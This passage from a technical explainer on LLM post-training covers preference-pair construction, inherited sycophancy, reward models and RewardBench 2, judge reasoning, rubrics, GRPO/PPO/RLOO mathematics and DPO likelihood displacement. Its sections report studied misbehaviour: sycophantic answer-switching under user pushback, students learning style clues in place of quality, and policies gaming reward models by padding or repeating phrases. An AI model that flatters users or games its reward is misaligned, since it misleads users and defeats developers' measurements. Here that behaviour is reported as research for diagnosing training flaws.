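To measure the damage, Curci and colleagues took the judged dataset made for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and kept its prompts. They generated new responses with five different pairs of models, one pair at a time, and trained several students with DPO. They also built a version in which nine models of varying strength wrote the responses. Benchmark scores, not a judge, determined which models counted as stronger. The table gives the change in each student's average score, in percentage points:

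| Student | Single pairs (mean of five) | Nine models, no judge | Original judged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | −0.14 | not tested | +4.80 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Curci and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B on four benchmarks instead of seven. The five pairs gave changes between −0.88 and +0.67, and none came close to matching the judged data.

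The single-pair data contained strong clues to which response was chosen. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the chosen response was longer in 55% of the original pairs. OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length difference, but formatting distinguished the responses. On maths problems, a simple classifier using only features such as bold text and answer markers separated chosen from rejected responses well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

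During training, students also became much more accurate at telling chosen from rejected responses on single-pair data, without a matching improvement on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues take this to mean that the students learned the clues instead of quality. The evidence is indirect, since a large difference in quality would also make the responses easy to tell apart, and the researchers didn't retrain the students with the clues removed. Using nine models to write the responses closed at most about two-fifths of the gap to the judged data, so variety among the models explains only part of the judged data's advantage.

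### Why the results conflict

Olmo 3's delta pairs raised its average by 5.7 points without judged data, and Geng and colleagues matched the results of judged data on two models. The choice of benchmarks can't explain why Curci and colleagues' results conflict with Geng and colleagues', because both groups measured instruction following with IFEval and school maths with GSM8K. Geng and colleagues' best pair improved their Tülu 3 model by more than seven points on each benchmark, while single pairs in Curci and colleagues' tests changed OLMo 2 1B by −0.3 and +0.5 points.

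The choice of students is one likely reason for the weak results. The successes came from 7B and 8B models that had just finished SFT. OLMo 2 1B is much smaller, and most of Curci and colleagues' other students were finished chat models. Their Mistral model gained little even from judged data. Some pairs may also have been too strong for the student. Gemma 2 27B and 9B are both far stronger than a 1B model, much like the 72B and 32B pair that hurt Geng and colleagues' student. But that doesn't explain the weak results with Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected model.

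Training settings may also matter. Curci and colleagues found that the highest learning rate they used for judged data often damaged models trained on single pairs, so they also tried rates up to 100 times lower. Rates that low may leave a model almost unchanged, which would be consistent with the near-zero average changes. Olmo 3's developers, by contrast, tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate, because performance on some skills peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then declined.

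Most plausibly, single-pair data always contains these clues, and how much harm they do depends on the student and the settings. Training the 1B model on Geng and colleagues' own best pair would help test this.

### Sycophancy inherited from the models that write the pairs

The two models that write a pair of responses can also pass on an unwanted trait while benchmark scores improve. One such trait is sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. Models can learn this from raters who reward agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced it instead to the models that write the pairs.

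Blank and colleagues' test has two turns. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The user then objects with one of 11 challenges, which range from "Are you sure?" to a claim that a textbook contradicts the answer. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model switches to a wrong answer. The test uses 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly, so differences in knowledge don't affect the comparison.

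Olmo 3 7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed near 32% after the final reinforcement learning stage. Its DPO data contained 125,000 delta pairs, 125,000 judged pairs and 10,000 longer conversations. Training on only the judged pairs gave a rate of 21%. Training on only the delta pairs gave 35% in the paper's text but 38% in its results table. When the labels were reversed, so that the model learned to prefer Qwen3 0.6B's responses, the rate was 0.6%.

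Qwen3 32B switched 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B switched 0.6% of the time, so the student became far more sycophantic than either model that wrote its data. Similarly, Geng and colleagues' student wrote far more headings than its examples contained.

Blank and colleagues then trained 15 more student models on pairs of responses generated by nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. They compared each student's rate with $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates of the models that generated the chosen and rejected responses. This quantity accounted for 76% of the variation between students. They chose a ratio because DPO rewards a response according to how much more likely the model behind the chosen responses is to generate it than the model behind the rejected ones.

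Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the correlation might partly reflect size. Two cases in the paper's results separate the explanations, and they disagree:

- OLMo 2 32B is less sycophantic than OLMo 2 7B. Preferring the 32B model left the student at 12%, and preferring the 7B model raised it to 18%, as the theory predicts.
- Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B. Preferring the 14B model nevertheless raised the student to 25%, and preferring the 4B model lowered it to 7%.

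The writers' own sycophancy seems to matter, then, but something else that differs between large and small models probably contributes.

The effect also appeared with six direct methods other than DPO (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO), at rates between 32% and 45%, although nearly half of the answers from the model with the highest rate were unreadable. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone gave 21%, so most of the increase depends on the contrast with the rejected responses.

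The data does not look sycophantic, and on the surface its labels favour correcting the user. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and only 11 involve a user correcting a fact. An AI judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

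Blank and colleagues also tried filtering the data. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activations on the test questions, then removed the pairs whose two responses differed in a similar direction. Removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although the same technique had worked on another unwanted behaviour in earlier research. They also searched for the 25,000 most sycophantic delta pairs, but with Olmo 3's own training settings, training on these had no more effect than training on 25,000 random pairs. The signal appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

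Tülu 3's original judged pairs, by contrast, lowered the switching rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27%. This is good evidence that the increase comes from the models that wrote the responses, not from the prompts. The evidence covers only trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of pressure. When the user named a specific wrong option, Olmo 3 already switched 97.5% of the time before DPO, which left little room for an increase.

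### Choosing generators and auditing pairs

The two responses in a pair should differ clearly in quality but otherwise be as alike as possible, so quality alone is a poor basis for choosing the models that write them. Olmo 3's developers kept weak models in the pool so that the rejected responses would be clearly worse. Blank and colleagues recommend using models with similar levels of sycophancy, and say that the practical way to find them is to use a judge and a large pool of models. The same reasoning applies to any trait a developer cares about, such as how often a model refuses requests. Measuring the trait in each candidate model before generating any data takes little compute.

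Adding delta pairs to judged pairs may make a model more sycophantic even as it improves benchmark scores. In Olmo 3's experiments, adding them raised the benchmark average by three points. In Blank and colleagues' tests, the full mixture produced a sycophancy rate of 32%, compared with 21% for judged pairs alone.

Curci and colleagues' formula can be used as a simple check for style differences within pairs. A developer can count features such as length, lists and bold text in the chosen and rejected responses, separately for maths, code and chat, and look for large differences. A classifier that sees only those features can catch combinations that the individual counts miss. If it identifies the chosen response much more than half the time, the pairs need more varied writers or stricter filtering.

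No such audit would have found the sycophancy in Olmo 3's data, so developers also need to test the trained model. Training a second copy with the labels reversed helps show whether the pairs cause a change in behaviour. But a small trial can understate the change. With 10,000 delta pairs, Olmo 3's sycophancy rate rose only from 12% to 14%, and it took about 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the released DPO model.

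## Reward models and reinforcement learning

Labelled pairs cover only the responses that someone compared, but a reward model trained on them can score any response.

### From labels to a loss

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next token, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. The model outputs this number after reading the prompt and the whole response.

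The loss follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Write $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r_\phi$ for the score from a reward model with weights $\phi$. The probability of one observed label is then $\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r))$. If the labels are independent, the probability of all $N$ of them is the product of these terms, and training looks for the weights that make it as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

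$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x_i, y_{c,i}) - r_\phi(x_i, y_{r,i})\big)$$

A pair contributes a loss of 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the lead is $-(1-\sigma(\text{lead}))$, so the pairs the model gets wrong have the most influence. The slope's magnitude is 0.73 when the chosen response trails by 1 and 0.05 when it leads by 3.

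### What a score means

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding any amount $c(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$ leaves these differences unchanged, so the labels can't determine $c(x)$. A score of 7 on one prompt and 4 on another therefore doesn't show that the first response is better. The ideal policy doesn't depend on $c(x)$, which adds the same constant to the expected reward whatever the policy does, but $c(x)$ does affect training in practice, as the discussion of baselines below explains.

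The difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt predicts how often labellers will prefer the higher-scoring one, not how much better it is. If 95% of labellers prefer the version of an answer without a typo, its reward should be about 3 higher, even though the improvement is tiny.

Training itself can also produce large score leads. Most datasets have one label per pair, and the loss on a correctly ordered pair keeps falling as the lead grows. A model that trains for long enough on the same pairs can become far more confident than labellers' judgements would justify, so developers traditionally trained on the data for only one pass.

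The score also doesn't show why a response won. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VRM* that mapping a response straight to a number lets a reward model pick up misleading cues, which a policy can exploit by repeating key phrases or padding its answers. Their method first estimates how much each objective, such as safety or helpfulness, matters for the prompt, then combines those weights with features of the response.

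### RewardBench 2

One way to test a reward model is to give it response pairs with known labels and count how often it scores the chosen response higher. *RewardBench* (2024) did this for chat, reasoning and safety. Other benchmarks followed. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), RM-Bench tests whether a reward model's scores respond to subtle changes in content but not to changes in style, and RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios.

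Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the task harder. For most of their 1,865 prompts, the reward model must give the one correct response a higher score than three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are real messages to chatbots that earlier benchmarks had not used. The final score is a plain average over six domains, shown here with the results of the best model in the paper, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork:

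| Domain | Prompts | What separates correct from incorrect responses | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Absence of factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meeting a constraint such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | The right answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complying or refusing as appropriate | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Staying on the topic of the request | 98.4 |
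| Ties | 102 | Being any one of several valid answers | 81.2 |

The Ties domain tests calibration. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request to name a colour of the rainbow, so a reward model should score both above any wrong answer and give the two similar scores. A reward model that scored some valid answers much higher than others would teach the policy to give only the higher-scoring ones.

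The Skywork model averaged 84.1, ahead of general-purpose models acting as judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5). Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that the starting model mattered a lot. In maths, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat ones built on Llama models ten times as large. They trained eight of their 18 best reward models with two passes through the data, so the traditional single pass isn't always best.

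More recent scores look higher, partly because researchers have changed the task. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops the Ties domain and splits each remaining prompt into three pairs. On this version, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.1 and GPT-5 without extended reasoning scored highest, at 93.4. A model that orders 93.4% of pairs correctly could pick the right response out of four between 80% and 93% of the time, depending on how many of its mistakes fall on the same prompts. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) also drops Ties but keeps the choice among four, so two scores labelled "RewardBench 2" may not be comparable.

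### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts how well it performs in two uses. One is best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates several responses and the reward model picks one. They used each of 113 reward models to rank 16 responses per prompt from the Tülu 3 SFT model, then measured the accuracy of the top-ranked responses on seven benchmarks. That accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

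The relationship was much weaker for reinforcement learning. The researchers used PPO to train the same SFT model, which averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks, separately with each of 17 reward models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies about as good as Tülu 3's DPO model, which averaged 60.3. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These had started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, or had been trained on data with different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own starting model.

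Other experiments agree that a high score is not enough:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes on one 7B policy. Training with the 7B reward model tended to increase scores by making responses longer, while the 72B one kept lengths stable and gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME 2025, a maths competition. RewardBench scores didn't reliably predict which policy would do best on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests that an AI judge scores.
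- In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 42.3 on Arena-Hard before training, 39.2 after training with a 27B Skywork reward model, and 62.0 with the 7B reward model that the paper introduces. A 72B reward model gave 38.8, so size alone doesn't guarantee a good result.

The measured effect of a reward model also depends on the test. The 27B Skywork model that lowered the Arena-Hard score raised the policy's AlpacaEval score from 23.7 to 50.6, although both tests use AI judges on general requests.

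*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences. It reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its scores and results after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other personalised benchmarks. All three correlations are weak, and the values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which would be too few to distinguish 0.37 from zero.

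The difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning makes sense because best-of-n scores responses from a fixed model, while reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates, including kinds of response that no benchmark contains. Malik and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that training depends on how much the scores vary among the policy's own responses to a prompt. A reward model can order every pair correctly yet give the responses such similar scores that the policy learns slowly.

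### Models that reason before judging

A generative reward model writes an analysis of the responses before it gives a verdict. Developers often train such models with reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matches the label. A weakness of this method is that the model gets the reward even if its reasons are bad.

Lai and colleagues used two judges of nearly equal accuracy to train separate Qwen3 8B policies under the same settings. RRM-32B scored 88.5 on their version of RewardBench 2, and Qwen3 14B scored 87.9. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3 14B also improved on benchmarks, but the benchmark performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

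A judge model can prefer the right response for the wrong reason. One study tested for this by having Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preference label and checking whether the judge's reasons matched it. In one of the study's examples, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly, and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. On RewardBench 2, the reasons didn't match the reference in 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3 14B's.

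Lai and colleagues then trained judges with a stricter reward, which required both a correct verdict and matching reasons. The results for the 14B judge on HelpSteer3, and for the policies trained with it, were:

| Training of the 14B judge | Correct verdicts (%) | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons (%) | Policy's average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 40.0 | 59.1 |
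| Reward for the verdict only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 59.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 76.3 | 29.2 | 61.7 |

The policy averaged 53.9 before this training. Rewarding the judge only for its verdicts made them more accurate but made its reasons worse, and the policy trained with that judge scored almost no higher than the one trained with the original judge. Most of the improvement from the stricter reward came on open-ended chat. Results were similar with the smaller 8B judge, though its policy's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 32.0 to 26.9.

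Lai and colleagues also report that the policy's average correlated at 0.38 with the judge's accuracy on RewardBench 2, and at 0.92 with the share of verdicts that were both correct and well reasoned. The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. Across the six trained policies whose scores the paper lists, none of which used RRM-32B, the two correlations are about 0.66 and 0.81. Checking the reasons still seems useful, but accuracy is more informative than the published figures suggest. The method also treats Gemini's explanations as correct, but a judge could have a good reason that Gemini didn't mention.

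### Rubrics

A rubric splits the question of whether a response is good into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. For an email to a professor about late work, the criteria might be that it apologises, gives a reason and proposes a new deadline. With $c_k = 1$ if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ for the importance of that criterion, a common way to compute the reward is

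$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric for an email gives an apology a weight of 2 and two other criteria, one of which is a new deadline, a weight of 1 each. An email that lacks only the new deadline scores 0.75. This score is easier to inspect than a single number from a neural network, and rubrics extend checkable rewards towards tasks that no program can grade. But someone has to write the criteria, and a policy can learn to satisfy each one without producing a good response.

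A judge's results depend strongly on who writes the rubric. Wizwand's *Preference Prediction on RewardBench 2*, a page that collects published results, lists an April 2026 experiment with two 8B judges:

| Judge | Reasoning only | Reasoning with its own rubric | Reasoning with a rubric from a 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 67.6 | 69.4 | 73.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | 45.6 | 40.8 | 59.6 |

Writing its own rubric hurt Tülu and helped Qwen slightly, but Qwen was still no more accurate than the base model, which scored 69.7. Rubrics from the larger model helped both judges, but this may be because the larger model knows more about the task, not because a checklist is a better format. The experiment measured only the judges' accuracy, and Lai and colleagues' results show that this may not carry over to a policy. Even a good rubric can't prevent every mistake, and *Beyond Rubrics* includes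 a category for errors with other causes in its analysis of failures on RewardBench 2.

### One training step

Once a developer has a reward model, each step of reinforcement learning follows the same outline:

1. **Sample.** The policy generates one or more responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. **Score.** The reward model gives each response a number.
3. **Subtract a baseline.** The program subtracts an estimate of the score that the policy would normally get on that prompt. The result is the advantage, which is positive for better-than-usual responses.
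4. **Update.** The program changes the policy's weights to make responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.
5. **Apply the KL penalty.** The program compares the policy's probabilities with the reference model's and penalises the policy for moving away. Depending on the implementation, the penalty either reduces the score before step 3 or forms a separate term in the update.

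The update works because of a short identity. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can estimate it from samples without knowing how the reward model works inside.

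Subtracting a baseline $b$ makes the estimate far less noisy without changing this average, because $\mathbb{E}[b\,\nabla \log \pi] = b\,\nabla \sum_y \pi = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$. Suppose four responses score 101, 102, 103 and 106. Without a baseline, the update pushes all four up by nearly equal amounts, so the useful differences between them have little effect. Preference labels don't determine a constant added to every score, such as the 100 points these responses share.

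The penalty for each sampled response is usually $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. If a response has 200 tokens and each is 5% more probable under the policy than under the reference model, the logarithm is $200 \times \ln 1.05 \approx 9.8$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, the penalty is about 0.49 points of reward.

The main algorithms differ in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of each update, according to the *Reinforcement Learning* chapter of Lambert's online textbook.

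### REINFORCE with leave-one-out baselines, and GRPO

REINFORCE is the plain version of the update above. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt and sets each response's baseline to the average score of the others. This meets the proof's requirement that a response's own score not influence its baseline.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also compares responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

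$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

Take four responses with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3, and the differences from it are −2, −1, 0 and 3. Their squares add up to 14, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt{14/4} \approx 1.87$. Dividing the differences by 1.87 gives the GRPO advantages:

| Score | Average of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
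|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 |

The response with a score of 3 has no effect on the update, although its score is positive. The code in Lambert's textbook divides by the sample standard deviation, which uses a variance of $14/3$ instead of $14/4$. This makes the advantages −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39. The difference shrinks as groups get larger.

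RLOO's advantages are the differences from the group mean multiplied by $K/(K-1)$, here 4/3, so RLOO and GRPO give the responses to a prompt the same relative weights. They differ in how much weight each prompt gets. Scores of 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06 give the same GRPO advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6, but RLOO advantages 100 times smaller. GRPO therefore gives as much weight to a prompt whose responses hardly differ, where the reward model's ranking may be mostly noise, as to one where a response scores clearly higher than the rest. If all the scores are equal, the prompt provides no learning signal under either method.

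### PPO's clipping and value model

Generating responses is slow, so developers often make several updates from the same batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the model that wrote the responses. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) corrects for this with the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO then limits how much the policy can gain by changing that ratio:

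$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, take a token that had a probability of 0.10 when sampled. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rising once the probability passes 0.12, which removes the incentive to increase it further. If its advantage is negative, the incentive to reduce the probability disappears once it falls below 0.08. Because of the minimum, clipping doesn't prevent the objective from correcting an update in the wrong direction. For example, if the advantage is positive but the probability has dropped to 0.05, the objective still favours raising it. GRPO normally uses the same clipping.

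Clipping limits how much the policy changes on each batch, but many small clipped updates can still move it far from the reference model. The KL penalty limits this cumulative movement over training.

PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second language model that trains alongside the policy. The value model predicts the final reward from an unfinished response, and changes in its prediction indicate which parts of the response helped or hurt. If the prediction falls from 2.0 to 1.2 over one sentence, the tokens in that sentence tend to get a negative advantage, even if the prediction rises again later. RLOO and GRPO usually give every token in a response the same advantage, so when a good response contains a bad sentence, they reinforce that sentence too.

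A setting called lambda controls how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions. At 0, each token's advantage is the change in the prediction from one token to the next. At 1, it is the final reward minus the prediction at that token, which is noisier but depends less on the value model's accuracy. Developers usually choose a value in between.

PPO requires training another large model, the value model, in addition to the policy, reward model and frozen reference model that RLHF normally needs. Lambert attributes the popularity of REINFORCE-style methods to their lower memory use and simpler calculation of advantages. GRPO is especially common for reasoning tasks. Lambert also cautions that the data matter more than the choice of algorithm.

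### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

A reward model can be useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. If 20% of the language model's responses are good and the reward model always scores them above the bad ones, the best of 16 will be good 97% of the time, since $1 - 0.8^{16} \approx 0.97$. The language model's weights don't change, so the developer pays for the extra responses on every request.

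Best-of-n also limits how far the output moves from the original model. The KL divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 responses and 4.5 for 256. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit, so it needs a KL penalty.

In rejection sampling, the developer samples several responses to each training prompt, keeps those the reward model scores highest, and runs ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. This trains the gain from selecting better responses into the model's weights. The method needs no value model, advantage estimates or clipping, and the developer can repeat it with the improved model. However, it discards the low-scoring responses, so the model never learns directly what to avoid.

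Lambert describes how a developer can keep either the best response to each prompt or the highest-scoring responses overall. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 8 and 9, and two responses to another score 2 and 5. Keeping the top two overall takes both from the first prompt and discards the 5, even though it beat the other response to its prompt by the wider margin. Selecting within each prompt is usually safer because scores aren't comparable between prompts.

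### Where training becomes unstable

**Value model errors.** Lambert's textbook mentions the value model as a source of trouble in PPO. The value model has to predict a single reward that arrives at the end of a response, perhaps thousands of tokens later, while the policy keeps changing. When its predictions are wrong, PPO reinforces or discourages the wrong tokens. Using the scores of other responses as a baseline avoids this problem but requires several responses per prompt.

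**Reward scale.** Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on the ideal policy as dividing beta by 10. In the earlier example, with scores of 2 and 1, multiplying by 10 raises the probability of the better response from 73% to more than 99.99%. Two reward models that agree on every ranking can therefore need very different values of beta. Lambert describes reward whitening, which makes settings easier to reuse by rescaling the rewards in a batch to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But if the policy's responses become more alike, whitening also magnifies the small differences that remain, so the same beta restrains the policy less.

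**Sampling and training software.** Developers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute updates with another. Even with identical weights, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers or order calculations differently. If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.10 and the training program gives it 0.11, the ratio in PPO is 1.1 before the first update, which uses up half of the change that clipping allows. Small differences also accumulate over a response. A discrepancy of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, changes the probability of a 1,000-token response by a factor of 2.7.

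One remedy, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's update by the token's probability under the training program divided by its probability under the sampling program, and caps that ratio so that a few tokens can't dominate. The cap makes updates steadier but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected. Logging both probabilities for the same tokens before any update, when they should be equal, is a simple way to detect the problem.

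## Direct preference optimization and the falling probability of preferred answers

DPO optimizes the same objective as RLHF with a loss that takes only a few lines of code, but training often has the odd side effect of making the chosen responses less likely.

### Deriving the loss

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, derives DPO in four steps, starting from the shared objective for a single prompt. The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios over the policy's own responses, so the reward and the penalty fit into one expression:

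$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The distribution $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so they add up to 1. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is smallest when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. In the earlier example, with scores of 2 and 1, equal reference probabilities and a beta of 1, the multipliers are 7.39 and 2.72, giving probabilities of 73% and 27%.

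This step assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses and that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. The result is exact but impractical to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ possible responses of 200 tokens.

The second step rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the best policy:

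$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term, called the implicit reward, is positive for responses that are more likely under the policy than under the reference model. In the example, the implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62, and adding $\beta \log Z(x) = 1.62$ restores the scores of 2 and 1. The formula holds only if the policy is exactly optimal for that reward.

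The third step puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. This step assumes that labellers' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and looks for the weights that make the observed labels most probable, as in reward model training:

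$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(u),\qquad u=\beta\,(\Delta_c-\Delta_r)$$

Here $\Delta_c$ is the chosen response's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, so $\beta\Delta_c$ is its implicit reward. $\Delta_r$ is the same difference for the rejected response. The program averages this loss over all pairs. The derivation assumes independent labels and enough data to determine the policy, but a real dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses.

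Each pair requires the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half.

### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,(\nabla_\theta\Delta_c-\nabla_\theta\Delta_r)$$

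Training moves against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen response to become more likely and the rejected one to become less likely, with equal weight. The weight $\sigma(-u)$ is the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong label. It starts at 0.5 for every pair because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. It approaches 0 as the implicit rewards favour the chosen response more strongly, and 1 as they favour the rejected response more strongly.

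Beta determines how far the policy has to move before this weight fades. At a beta of 0.1, the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's must increase by about 22 for the weight to drop to 0.1. The required increase is 2.2 at a beta of 1 and 220 at a beta of 0.01. Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO never samples from the policy to measure its KL divergence from the reference model, so it controls that divergence only indirectly.

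### How the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely

Take a single pair with a beta of 0.1:

| Case | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | $u$ | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| Both fall slightly | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
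| Both fall a lot | −5 | −18 | 1.3 | 0.241 | 0.21 |

The second row shows the intended result, with the chosen response becoming about 7 times more likely and the rejected one 20 times less likely. The third row has the same loss, although both responses have become less likely. In the last row, the loss is even lower, but the chosen response is about 150 times less likely than at the start ($e^5 \approx 148$). The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes, so it can be the same whether the chosen response becomes more likely or just falls more slowly than the rejected one.

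This fall in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement, and it is common in practice. Lambert shows a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens while the chosen log-probability drifts down.

### Where the lost probability goes

A model's probabilities for all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so if both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses must become more likely. Rafailov and colleagues left open how a DPO policy would behave outside its training distribution. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) traced where the lost probability went in a setting small enough to inspect.

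They gave models a statement and asked for a one-word answer on whether the model agreed with it. After a short round of SFT, they ran DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of words. The table shows the preferred word's probability at the start and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preference trained | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
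| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
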